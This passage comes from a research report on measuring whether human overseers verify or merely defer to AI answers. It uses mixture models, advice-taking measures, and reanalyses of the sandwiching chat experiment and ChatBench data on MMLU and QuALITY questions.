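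Research on automated decision aids has already produced some of the data that the oversight tree needs. In *Automated decision aids*, people looked for conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task, with and without an aid. Compared with working alone, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, each of 24 participants made 2,400 such decisions, unaided or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. That is enough to estimate *T* and *b* for each person, and the unaided decisions would provide the baseline. Both groups of researchers instead fitted models of how evidence builds up over time. Conflict detection is also very different from judging a legal or medical answer, because the person and the aid assess the same display, and the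 person can check the aid only by looking at the display again.

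## Mixture models: inferring the answer a person would have given alone

The oversight tree can't separate knowledge from checking without unaided answers to comparable questions. Researchers can collect these by making people answer before they see the AI's answer, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes this order in its definition of reliance. Outside the laboratory, the AI's answer often appears together with the question, and nobody records what the person would have said alone. Someone who then gives the AI's answer may have switched to it or agreed with it all along. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the usual counts of accepted and rejected advice don't distinguish these two cases.

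*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes each case as having two potential decisions, one with the AI's recommendation and one without. Only one of them happens. Randomly withholding the recommendation shows what people would have decided without it on average, but not what a particular person would have decided in a particular case. To estimate that, researchers can use a mixture model, in which each response, or each person, belongs to one of several hidden classes, here "already agreed" and "switched".

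### The hidden answer

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built such a model for a task in which people name the object in a noisy image. The first part uses only the trials without AI help. It is an item-response model, a kind of model that psychologists use to score tests, and it estimates the probability *u* that a given person would get a given image right alone:

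log(*u* / (1 − *u*)) = *sa* − *d*

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the image's difficulty, and *s* measures how sharply the image separates more able from less able people. If *s* = 1, a person with ability 1 is right 73% of the time on an image of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 2 (own calculation).

Nobody has to see the same image both with and without help. If most people got an image wrong when they worked alone, and this person is about as accurate as they are on other images, this person would probably have got it wrong too. The model assumes that people who are wrong choose at random among the other *L* − 1 labels.

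The second part adds the advice. The person forms an answer of their own, which the researchers don't see. If it matches the AI's answer, the person keeps it. If it doesn't, the person switches to the AI's answer with probability *α* and otherwise keeps their own. Averaging over the possible hidden answers gives the probabilities of the final answers that researchers do see. With *q* = (1 − *u*)/(*L* − 1) as the probability of any particular wrong label:

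P(right answer, if the AI is right) = *u* + (1 − *u*)*α*

P(the AI's answer, if the AI is wrong) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*α*

P(right answer, if the AI is wrong) = *u*(1 − *α*)

In each of the first two lines, the first term is prior agreement and the second is switching. (The paper's equation omits the third line, but the probabilities don't sum to 1 without it.) Unaided trials supply *u*, so the assisted answers can determine *α*.

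Tejeda and colleagues let the switching rate *α* vary with the person's self-rated confidence (low, medium or high), the confidence that the AI displays (four levels) and the AI's accuracy (three levels). This gives 36 switching rates for the population, and individuals can deviate from them. On assisted trials, the model has to infer both the answer and the confidence rating the person would have given alone.

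The fitting procedure first works out the most probable hidden answer on each assisted trial, then treats that answer as if it had been observed. This shortcut may matter because, under the model's assumptions, the right label is the most probable answer whenever *u* is above 1/*L*, which is about 6% with 16 labels (own derivation). Taken literally, the procedure would therefore record right answers for images that people would usually get wrong. Tejeda and colleagues note that researchers could estimate everything in one joint step, which would preserve the uncertainty about the hidden answer.

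### The image experiments

The images showed everyday objects from 16 categories, such as chairs, bears and trucks, under eight levels of noise. People were almost always right at the lowest level and close to guessing at the highest. For the AI, Tejeda and colleagues trained an image classifier to three levels of accuracy. Classifier A was worse than people on average, B was about as good, and C was better. Participants didn't know how accurate their classifier was, but they saw the right answer after every trial.

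In the first experiment, 60 people saw the AI's advice alongside the image on 192 trials and worked alone on another 64. In the second, 75 people gave an answer on each of 192 trials before seeing the advice, and could then change it. Researchers could count the second group's switches directly, so they used this group to check the model.

Final accuracy with classifiers A, B and C was 57%, 62% and 68% when the advice came with the image, and 56%, 61% and 65% when people answered first. The switching rates the model inferred for the first group showed the same pattern as those observed in the second. In both, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI displayed high confidence, and when the AI was more accurate overall.

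This match is encouraging but only qualitative. Tejeda and colleagues mention some differences in the size of the rates and report no single measure of how closely the rates agree. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison tests the average pattern, not the model's inference about any one hidden answer. A more direct test would be to hide the second group's recorded first answers, infer them from the final answers, and see how often the inference was right.

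### Switching and checking

The model separates prior agreement with the AI from switches to its answer. Suppose an overseer gives the AI's answer on 80 of 100 questions on which the AI is right. If unaided trials show that the overseer would have got 60 right alone, the other 20 agreements are switches. *α* is the share of the remaining 40 questions on which the overseer switched, so *α* = 20/40 = 0.5. If the unaided figure is 75, the same 80% agreement includes only 5 switches, and *α* = 5/25 = 0.2 (own calculation).

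It does not distinguish an overseer who switches after checking from one who switches out of deference. The table shows two overseers who each disagree with the AI on 100 questions. For simplicity, suppose their first answers are known. Petra takes the AI's answer half the time without checking, while Omar takes it only when he has verified it (own calculation).

| Overseer | Switches when the AI is right (80 questions) | Switches when the AI is wrong (20 questions) | Estimated *α* |
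|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Omar | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |

A model with a single switching rate for right and wrong advice gives both overseers the same estimate. It would fit Omar less well, because it would predict 40 switches to right answers where he made 50, and would therefore underestimate how much the AI helped him. When Tejeda and colleagues used their model to predict data they held back, it did somewhat underestimate the benefit of assistance, possibly because people could tell right advice from wrong better than the displayed confidence alone allowed. For example, someone told that a grey blur is a bear can look again and see the bear. The shortcut in the fitting procedure or the coarse confidence levels could also have produced the error.

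Tejeda and colleagues also compared people's switching rates with randomly generated ones. People's rates would have given higher accuracy than 97%, 87% and 92% of the random ones for classifiers A, B and C, respectively. This measure grades the strategy for taking advice, so it rewards good deference. The best strategy in the analysis was to always take the advice at some combinations of confidence and never at others, which an overseer could do without looking at the image again.

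### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

The model can be extended to let people switch at a rate *α*ᵣ when the advice is right and *α*ᵥᵥ when it is wrong. Researchers can measure both rates directly when people answer before seeing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, looks at cases where the first answer differs from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to (*α*ᵥᵥ) and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they don't switch to (1 − *α*ᵣ).

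A gap between the two rates doesn't prove that people are checking, because displayed confidence can also produce one, just as it can distort estimates of *T*. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements when it displays high confidence and 30% when it displays low confidence, whatever the question. Suppose also that, of 100 disagreements at each level, the AI is right in 90 at high confidence and 40 at low confidence. People then switch in 65% of the cases where the AI is right and 37% of the cases where it is wrong, without examining any question, even though there is no gap within either confidence level (own calculation).

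Researchers can't assume that the display has little influence. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave the same kind of image task to 135 people and showed about half of them the classifier's confidence. Seeing it raised the odds of switching by 56% with the worst classifier and lowered them by 30% with the best.

Difficulty can bias the comparison in the other direction. People switch more on hard questions, and the AI is more often wrong on them, so *α*ᵥᵥ can come out too high and hide real checking. The extended model therefore needs both controls:

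log(*α* / (1 − *α*)) = *c* + *gR*

Here *R* is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* depends on the difficulty of the question, the displayed confidence and the person's own confidence. The new parameter, *g*, is zero if people switch equally often to right and wrong advice when difficulty and both kinds of confidence are equal (own derivation). An experiment would build in both controls if it assigned the AI's errors at random and displayed the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

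To get from switching to verification, consider only people whose own answer would have been wrong, on questions with more than two options. Say the image shows a dog and the person would have said "cat". The AI says "dog" to some such people and "bear" to others. In terms of the oversight tree, they don't know the answer, so they switch to "dog" if they verify it or if they side with the AI, and they switch to "bear" only if verification fails and they side with the AI:

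*α*ᵣ = *v* + (1 − *v*)*b*

*α*ᵥᵥ = (1 − *v*)*b*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *v* = *α*ᵣ − *α*ᵥᵥ. If 70% switch to "dog" and 50% to "bear", then *v* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This is my own derivation, and it assumes that people verify equally often in both groups and that the groups differ only in whether the advice is true.

In the original model, the final answer is always either the person's own or the AI's. This tree also allows a correct answer that neither of them started with. For example, a person who would have said "cat" may look harder after the AI says "bear" and correctly answer "dog". The extended model has to include such answers because they are among the clearest evidence of verification.

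With two options the comparison is harder. Anyone who disagrees with wrong advice must have started with the right answer, and some of these people know it. Take overseers who practise selective deference. They are right 70% of the time alone, because they know 40% of the answers and guess the rest, and they take the AI's answer on 90% of the questions they don't know. They switch to 90% of the right advice they disagree with but only 39% of the wrong advice, a gap of 51 points with no checking at all (own calculation). On two-option questions the formula has to correct for this:

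*v* = *α*ᵣ − *α*ᵥᵥ*u* / (1 − *u*)

For these overseers it gives *v* = 0 (own derivation, with the same assumptions as before).

### Classes of trials and classes of people

The model of Tejeda and colleagues assigns a hidden class to each trial, so the same person can already agree with the AI on one image and switch to its answer on the next. A mixture model can instead assign each person to one class for the whole experiment. If people switched on half of all disagreements, that could mean that everyone switches half of the time, or that half of the people always switch and the rest never do.

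Researchers can distinguish these possibilities from each person's record, but not from the total. If each person has ten disagreements and everyone switches at random half of the time, only about 0.2% of people will switch on all ten or on none (own calculation). If there are instead two fixed classes, one that always switches and one that never does, 100% will. With only one disagreement per person, the two mixtures fit the data equally well.

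*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture of "types of decision-maker" to three existing data sets on predicting diabetes, loan defaults and people's incomes. The types differ in how much they mind being wrong and in how strongly they respond to differences in expected benefit. The best-fitting model had two types for diabetes (with shares of 26% and 74%), three for loans (29%, 38% and 33%) and two for income (13% and 87%).

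The model assigns the hidden type separately on each trial, so these shares aren't necessarily proportions of people. A share of 26% could mean that about a quarter of the people decide in a certain way, or that everybody does so about a quarter of the time. The shares also don't measure checking, since the types don't differ in whether they verify the AI's answer.

*Mix and Match* also infers people's unaided judgements without using any unaided trials. It assumes that a logistic formula relates these judgements to features of the case, such as a loan applicant's income and credit score. For two of the tasks, Lu and colleagues had real unaided judgements from pilot studies. The inferred judgements predicted these about as well as a model trained on the pilot data did, and better when the pilot data were scarce. This could save researchers a lot of work when each case is a set of numbers,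 but it is hard to see what the equivalent features would be for a legal argument.

People may also change during an experiment. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* proposes a Markovian approach, in which a person's hidden state on one trial depends on their state on the trial before. For example, an overseer could check everything at first and gradually come to defer as the AI proves reliable. Models that use fixed classes of people or independent classes of trials would not represent this change well.

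If checking is a trait of certain people, an organisation can test its overseers and keep the careful ones. If everyone checks some answers and accepts others unchecked, it would do better to find out which questions people don't check. Sorting people requires records of how they respond to errors. If careful overseers switch to wrong advice 20% of the time and deferential ones 90%, a careful overseer is 8 times as likely as a deferential one to refuse a single piece of wrong advice, and 64 times as likely to refuse two out of two (own calculation). But if the AI is right 95% of the time, an overseer sees on average only one wrong answer in 20 questions, so the organisation might have to plant some.

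### Whether people use advice, and how much

So far, a person has either taken the AI's answer or not. Many advice experiments ask for a number instead, such as a price or a probability, and people can then move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and changes to 155 has moved 5/13 of the way to the advice, a weight of 0.38. The average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) warn in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* against reading this average as a description of what individuals do. An average of 0.3 could come from people who all move 30% of the way, or from 30% who adopt the advice completely and 70% who ignore it.

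Their model has two stages. In the first, a person declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or compromises. The second applies only to people who compromise, and determines how far they move. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed a study in which people had followed advice from algorithms more than advice from other people, they traced the difference to the first stage, where participants were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But people and studies varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

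*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar two-stage model, called activation-integration, in which people first decide whether to use advice (activation) and then how much to change their answer (integration). Over 1,100 crowdworkers made judgments such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic, placing a slider between two options before and after receiving advice. The researchers counted a person as activated if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its width. In the four main experiments, this happened on 34% to 54.5% of responses.

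Everyone received the same advice, but some participants thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from people. The label changed how often they used the advice by about 6 percentage points in each task, but didn't detectably change how far they moved their answers when they used it. Participants changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as AI on three tasks, and less often on sarcasm, the one task where they expected people to do better. Since the advice was identical, this looks like deference based on beliefs about the source.

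Activation still doesn't show whether an overseer deferred or checked. An overseer who looks up the distance between two cities and finds exactly the AI's figure has a weight of 1, the same as someone who copied it. If they check the AI's answer, find it wrong and keep their own, their weight is 0, the same as someone who ignored the advice. Activation also depends on whether the person already agreed with the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people whose first answer agreed with it were less likely to move the slider, partly because those who were already nearly certain had no room to move it.

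Gradual changes can also look like all-or-nothing switches when researchers record only the final choice. Suppose an overseer gives "lungs" a 30% chance and the AI gives it 90%. If the overseer gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3, they move to 48% and still answer "skin", but with a weight of 0.4 they move to 54% and answer "lungs" (own calculation). This small difference in weight determines whether a switch is counted in *α*.

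### Concealed advice

Experimenters can also measure prior agreement without modelling anyone's ability. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024), 153 people chose repeatedly between pairs of cards that paid out with different, unknown probabilities. A computer-generated "teacher" picked a card on every trial, but participants saw its choice on only 60% of them. The remaining trials show how often people agree with the teacher without seeing its choice.

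People chose the teacher's card on 48% of concealed trials and 66% of revealed ones. If seeing the advice never pushed anyone away from the recommended card, it changed the choice on 18% of the revealed trials, or about 35% of those on which people would otherwise have chosen a different card (own calculation). A researcher who had only the 66% figure could easily have mistaken it for the rate of advice-taking.

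Pereg and colleagues then asked why people followed the teacher. Their best-fitting model contained both learning from the teacher's record and a fixed bias towards following advice. The bias was visible the first time people saw a new teacher's advice, before they had any experience of how good it was. There was also evidence of learning, because after a rewarded choice people were more likely to treat the teacher's next piece of advice in the same way, but only when they could see the advice. Both processes count as deference here because neither involves examining the particular recommendation, and the card task gives people nothing to examine. If a question came with sources, revealing the AI's answer might prompt some people to check it, and the same comparison would then count people who switched after checking the answer together with those who simply deferred to it.

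The design would be easy to copy in oversight experiments, since software can record the AI's answer to every question and show it on a random subset. It would also avoid the image model's assumption that people's unaided errors fall evenly over the wrong labels, which could seriously bias the results. Suppose that, on some images, 60% of people's unaided answers are right and 15% match the AI's wrong label because the blur looks like a bear. If everyone ignores the AI, 15% of answers will still match its wrong label. The model allows for only 2.7% matching by coincidence, so it would put the rate of switching to wrong advice at about 13% when it is actually zero (own calculation). Concealed trials would measure the 15% directly.

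### Response times and activity logs

Two overseers who give the same answer may take very different amounts of time, and one may have opened the AI's sources while the other didn't. *A Tutorial on Response-Time Extended Multinomial Processing Tree Models in Social Cognition* (Wilson, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) explains two ways of adding response times to a processing tree. The simpler one sorts each person's times into bins, so that "right" and "wrong" might become "fast and right", "slow and right", "fast and wrong" and "slow and wrong". Researchers then estimate how often each path through the tree ends in each bin. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the time distributions, but if the answers alone don't identify the tree's parameters, adding binned times usually won't make them identifiable.

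The other approach estimates how long each hidden step takes. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, that their durations follow exponential distributions, and that reading the question and pressing the key add a roughly normally distributed time. These assumptions make it possible to identify some trees that can't be identified from counts alone, but they can distort the results if they are false. In simulations, Gutkin and Heck found that methods without such assumptions were more robust but less able to detect real differences, especially in small samples.

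Researchers have used response times to settle at least one question that they couldn't settle with response counts. Wilson and colleagues report that the best-fitting model of the weapon identification task had racial associations interfering from the start of each trial. An equivalent result for oversight would suggest that people lean towards the AI's answer before they start to think about the question.

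Heck, Erdfelder and Kieslich (2018), in *Generalized Processing Tree Models*, extend the approach to other continuous measures, including records of how people gather information. Each path through the tree has its own distribution of times or movements, and the data are a mixture of these distributions, with weights given by the tree. They demonstrate this with computer mouse movements recorded as people sorted things into categories. For an overseer, the measure might be minutes spent searching or the number of sources opened.

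A mixture model can separate two paths to an answer only if they leave different traces, and the two that matter most for oversight may leave the same ones. An overseer who finds the answer and one who fails to find it and then sides with the AI may both spend twenty minutes and open six pages. An overseer may also answer slowly because they read slowly, are cautious, or know the answer and look it up to be safe. *A race to belief* (2025) models choices between AI and human informants as evidence accumulation, with separate parameters for caution and for how fast evidence builds up, and a change in either can lengthen response times. A fast answer doesn't rule out checking, since dividing one population figure by another takes a few seconds.

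Activity logs are more useful when researchers also know which of the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose overseers search on 60% of two-option questions, none of which they can answer from knowledge. When they search, they are right 85% of the time if the AI is right and 35% of the time if it is wrong. For these questions, the formula for *T* from the oversight tree gives 0.85 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.2, so one search in five succeeds. If people verify nothing without searching, *v* is therefore only 0.12, despite the 60% search rate (own calculation, assuming that overseers search and succeed equally often whether the AI is right or wrong). If overseers know some of the answers, the 0.2 includes knowledge, and researchers again need an unaided baseline to remove it.

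Experimenters can learn more by controlling how much time overseers have than by recording how much they use. If they randomly assign some overseers two minutes and others twenty, any difference in *T* between the groups must come from something the extra time made possible. Some of that difference could come from slow recall rather than checking. Experimenters can measure how much by setting the same two time limits for people who work without the AI or any sources.

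## A chat assistant for exam questions, and the reanalysis of its gains

Bowman and colleagues published the first test of sandwiching, a chat experiment, in 2022. People who could question an unreliable AI model got more answers right than either the model or they themselves did alone. Bowman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and a baseline for better methods. It is less clear how the participants did it, since deferring to the model selectively would also have beaten both scores.

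### Two tasks and eight people

The first task used MMLU, a large collection of four-option questions, mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The researchers expected the model to have specialist knowledge that the participants lacked, but to be fairly bad at combining it.

The second task used QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. The model had access to the full text. Participants could scroll through it and search it, but had to rely on the model to find most of what they needed.

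The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, small by later standards. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The published results cover four people per task, because the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well alone. Those excluded scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. The exclusions make sense because sandwiching needs overseers who know less than the model, but they also made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

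After each answer, the software showed the participant the correct one. Real overseers would not have this feedback, and it could help participants defer to the model as much as check it, because it shows them over time when the model is reliable. The feedback doesn't seem to have mattered much here, since accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions.

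| Percentage of right answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the "model alone" figure, the researchers gave the model the question and took whichever letter it rated most likely. For the best prompting method, they had it write out its reasoning 20 times, used a second model trained on human preferences to pick the best attempt, and then asked for an answer. On MMLU they also showed it five solved questions first.

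### What the participants said they did

The MMLU participants said they asked the model for definitions and specific facts before mentioning the question, which helped one of them "not get primed into believing false answers". They put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory in between, and looked for inconsistencies. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

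Much of this is evidence about the model, not the question, and it misleads when the model repeats a mistake. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked the model true-or-false questions, each in a new conversation, as others had recommended. The model denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work and praised democratic leadership. The participant chose "democratic", but the right answer was "authoritarian".

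Such errors often came with high confidence. The researchers combined the four participants' MMLU answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 questions and was right on 81% of those, so it was wrong at maximum confidence on about 16 questions (own calculation).

The QuALITY participants could check the model's answers even if the model was unreliable. They asked it for a quotation containing the answer, then searched the story for that quotation. When the model paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive word it had used, such as "Jupiter". A passage found this way is evidence about the story, so an overseer who reads it and sees that it settles the question has verified the answer.

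The weighted vote also raised accuracy with the model more on QuALITY, from 76.8% to 86.0%, than on MMLU, from 75.4% to 78.0%. Voting helps less when people make the same mistakes, as they do when they accept the same wrong answer from the model. The small gain on MMLU is therefore consistent with participants often deferring to the model, but it is weak evidence that they did. People who phrase their questions differently may get different answers from the model, and people with the same gap in their knowledge also tend to make the same mistakes.

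### The score that selective deference predicts

Suppose that the MMLU participants either knew an answer or guessed among four options. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then gives *k* = (4 × 0.572 − 1)/3 = 0.43. If they answered those questions themselves and took the model's answer on the rest, and the model was right 57.2% of the time on both kinds, their expected score was:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

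The observed score was 75.4% (own calculation). No checking is needed to account for it.

On QuALITY the same calculation gives *k* = 0.31 and a predicted score of 72.0%, about five points below the observed 76.8%. With the model's accuracy under the best prompting, the prediction is 77.3% (own calculation). Here *k* includes whatever people could find by skimming the story for five minutes without the model.

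The prediction closely matches the MMLU result, but it depends on three assumptions. The most doubtful is that the model was equally accurate on questions people knew and questions they didn't. If it was only 50% accurate on the questions they didn't know, it must have been about 67% accurate on those they did, and the prediction falls to 71.5%. That leaves four points unexplained, which people could have gained by verifying the model's answers to about 14% of the questions they didn't know (own calculation, assuming that verification was equally likely whether the model was right or wrong).

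The prediction also depends on which accuracy is used for the model. Participants had a conversation with the model rather than seeing the letter it rated most likely, and may have drawn better answers out of it. If those answers were as good as the ones from the best prompting, selective deference predicts 80.4% on MMLU, five points above the participants' score (own calculation). Depending on the prompting, the prediction therefore runs from 75.6% to 80.4% on MMLU and from 72.0% to 77.3% on QuALITY. The observed score is just below the range on MMLU and near the top of the range on QuALITY.

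The assumption that people either know or guess turns out to matter less. For four options, the prediction can be rewritten as a share of wrong answers:

error rate = 4/3 × (people's error rate alone) × (model's error rate)

On MMLU this is 4/3 × 0.428 × 0.428, or 24.4%, which gives a predicted accuracy of 75.6%. Suppose instead that people can rule out one wrong option on every question they don't know. Their score of 57.2% then implies that they know only 36% of the answers, but they will also reject the model's answer whenever it is the option they have ruled out. The loss from knowing fewer answers and the gain from rejecting some wrong ones cancel exactly, so the prediction is still 75.6%. The same is true if they can rule out two options. Both results are my own derivation, and they assume that the ruled-out options are a random choice among the wrong ones and that people who reject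 the model's answer guess among the options they have left.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. With four people answering the same 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between prediction and observation is between about 5 and 10 points, depending on how much the four agree. A match to within 0.2 points is therefore partly luck. The participants could also have verified a fifth of the unknown questions, or even two fifths, without a detectable change in the total score (own calculation).

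There is also direct evidence that deference can produce this kind of headline result. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged texts and logic problems, some of them with advice and explanations from an AI they could not question. On average, people with the AI outscored both people alone and the AI alone. The gains came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone.

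### The margin over the model

Let *m* be the model's accuracy. A selective deferrer scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, so the margin over the model is:

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m* − *m* = *k*(1 − *m*)

The margin is the share of questions on which the model is wrong and the overseer happens to know the right answer. With *k* = 0.43, it is 18 points for a model that is right 57.2% of the time, 8.6 points at 80%, 4.3 at 90% and 2.1 at 95% (own calculation). It shrinks to zero as *m* approaches 1, which is why Recchia and colleagues don't consider the strategy real oversight once models become more capable.

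A shrinking margin over the model does not by itself show that a strategy is poor, though. An overseer who also verifies answers, and sides with the model on everything else, beats it by *T*(1 − *m*), which also shrinks to zero as the model improves, because fewer errors are left to correct. It is fairer to compare the share of the model's errors that each overseer corrects, which is *k* for the selective deferrer and *T* for the one who checks. On questions that few people can answer, only *T* can stay high.

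In practice, the selective deferrer's margin probably shrinks faster than the formula suggests. If the model's accuracy differs between questions the overseer knows and questions the overseer doesn't, the margin is *k*(1 − *m*₁), where *m*₁ is the model's accuracy on the known questions (own derivation). As models improve, their remaining errors are likely to fall mostly on questions that few people can answer, so *m*₁ would approach 1 sooner than *m*.

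### Turns and right answers in the transcripts

Totals can't distinguish the strategies, so Recchia and colleagues examined the full transcripts, which Bowman's team provided for both tasks and for an additional replication with a stronger model. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect people to do better after longer conversations. The table gives the average number of messages participants sent.

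| Data | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | 0.013 |
| MMLU, stronger model | 3.61 | 5.80 | < 0.001 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | 0.97 |
| QuALITY, stronger model | 4.35 | 4.59 | 0.16 |

On MMLU, each additional message was associated with lower odds of a right answer, by about 7% in the original data and 15% in the replication. At the 7% rate, ten more messages would roughly halve the odds (own calculation). In both data sets, participants were also less likely to be right if they sent more than one message or reset the conversation at least once. Participants had significantly more separate conversations per question before wrong answers than before right ones, but only in the replication. In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent the model no messages.

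On QuALITY there was no relation between the length of the conversation and success, with either model.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that selective deference may explain some of the gains on MMLU. People who knew an answer gave it quickly and were usually right, while the others talked to the model and relied on its answer. They think this strategy would have helped little on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the story, and that this probably explains the different result.

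The best evidence here comes from the questions people answered without sending the model a message. They couldn't have been deferring to it on these questions, so their high accuracy shows that they knew many of the answers. This supports the first half of the proposed strategy, that people answered for themselves where they could.

The second half, that they deferred everywhere else, doesn't follow from the number of messages. Participants chose how long to talk, and hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Suppose an overseer knows none of the answers and tries to verify the model's answer to every question. On half of the questions this takes two messages and succeeds 90% of the time, and on the other half it takes eight messages and succeeds 30% of the time. When it fails, the overseer accepts the model's answer, which is right 57% of the time. Right answers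 would then follow an average of 4.5 messages and wrong ones about 7 (own calculation). This overseer would produce the pattern that Recchia and colleagues found, despite verifying 60% of the answers.

Difficulty may not be the full explanation. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 5,868 later conversations between people and AI models about exam questions, and compared conversations about the same question. Those with more turns contained worse replies from the AI, after allowing for how much the person wrote. People probably keep asking because the replies are unhelpful. If so, some conversations are long because they are going badly, and their length is weak evidence of whether asking again helps.

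The conversations also seem too long for simple deference, since someone who means to take the model's answer can ask for it once. The MMLU participants sent four or five messages per question on average, and typically reset the conversation twice. They seem to have tried to check the answers they didn't know. At least one such attempt, on the leadership question, failed and ended in deference, but nobody has counted how often this happened.

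The *p*-values for the original MMLU data should also be discounted somewhat, because the tests treat 399 conversations as independent when they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. Several of the results were close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and might not remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this. The replication's results are much stronger and in the same direction.

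The lack of a relation between conversation length and difficulty on QuALITY is hard to interpret. The time limit kept conversations short even when questions were hard, which would weaken any such relation whatever strategy people used. The number of messages hardly varied in the replication, but in the original data it varied about as much as on MMLU, so the limit can't be the full explanation. The argument that selective deference was useless on this task seems too strong. People working alone got 48.6% right, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so skimming must have given them some answers of their own. Selective deference also predicts the QuALITY score about as well as it predicts the MMLU score, if one allows for better prompting. If the strategy was in fact impractical on QuALITY, the success of that prediction weakens the evidence that similar predictions provide for the strategy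 on other tasks.

### Question-by-question data

To decide between the explanations, researchers need three facts about each assisted answer: how often comparable people get the question right alone, what answer the model gave in that conversation, and what the person finally chose. They can then look at questions that hardly anyone can answer alone and that the model got wrong. On these, selective deferrers will nearly always end with the model's wrong answer, while people who can verify will often end with the right one. The chat experiment doesn't show how often comparable people get the assisted questions right alone, because the researchers drew separate samples of questions for the assisted and unassisted conditions. The transcripts do contain the model's answers, but the published reanalysis counts messages and resets and does not compare participants' final answers with the model's.

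In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected all three for 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Riedl and Weidmann analysed the *ChatBench* conversations. In the main study, 650 people recruited online answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. Half had to answer each of the nine alone before they could use the AI, while the others could use it immediately, as in the chat experiment.

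The researchers also tested each model alone, 50 times per question, in two ways. In one test it could reply only with a letter, much like the "model alone" test in the chat experiment. In the other it could reply freely, as it would to a user. The table compares the score that selective deference predicts from each test with the score of people who went directly to the AI. All figures are percentages, and the predictions are this report's calculations from the formula above.

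| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone (letter / free) | Predicted (letter / free) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78 | 74 / 99 | 92 / 100 | 92 |
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41 | 49 / 85 | 60 / 88 | 70 |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28 | 44 / 73 | 46 / 74 | 52 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 96 / 97 | 98 / 98 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73 | 80 / 72 | 93 / 90 | 79 |
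| Elementary maths, Llama | 81 | 43 / 88 | 86 / 97 | 86 |
| High school maths, Llama | 45 | 30 / 64 | 49 / 74 | 62 |
| College maths, Llama | 40 | 30 / 41 | 44 / 53 | 46 |
| Physics, Llama | 46 | 57 / 62 | 69 / 73 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79 | 31 / 49 | 81 / 86 | 72 |

Predictions based on the letter-only accuracies are within one point of the observed scores on average, but only because errors for different subjects cancel. The predictions are too low for high school maths and too high for moral scenarios, and for a single subject they miss by 7 points on average and by as much as 14. The near-perfect match in the chat experiment also comes from a letter-only accuracy and a single average over many subjects, so it could also be due to errors cancelling.

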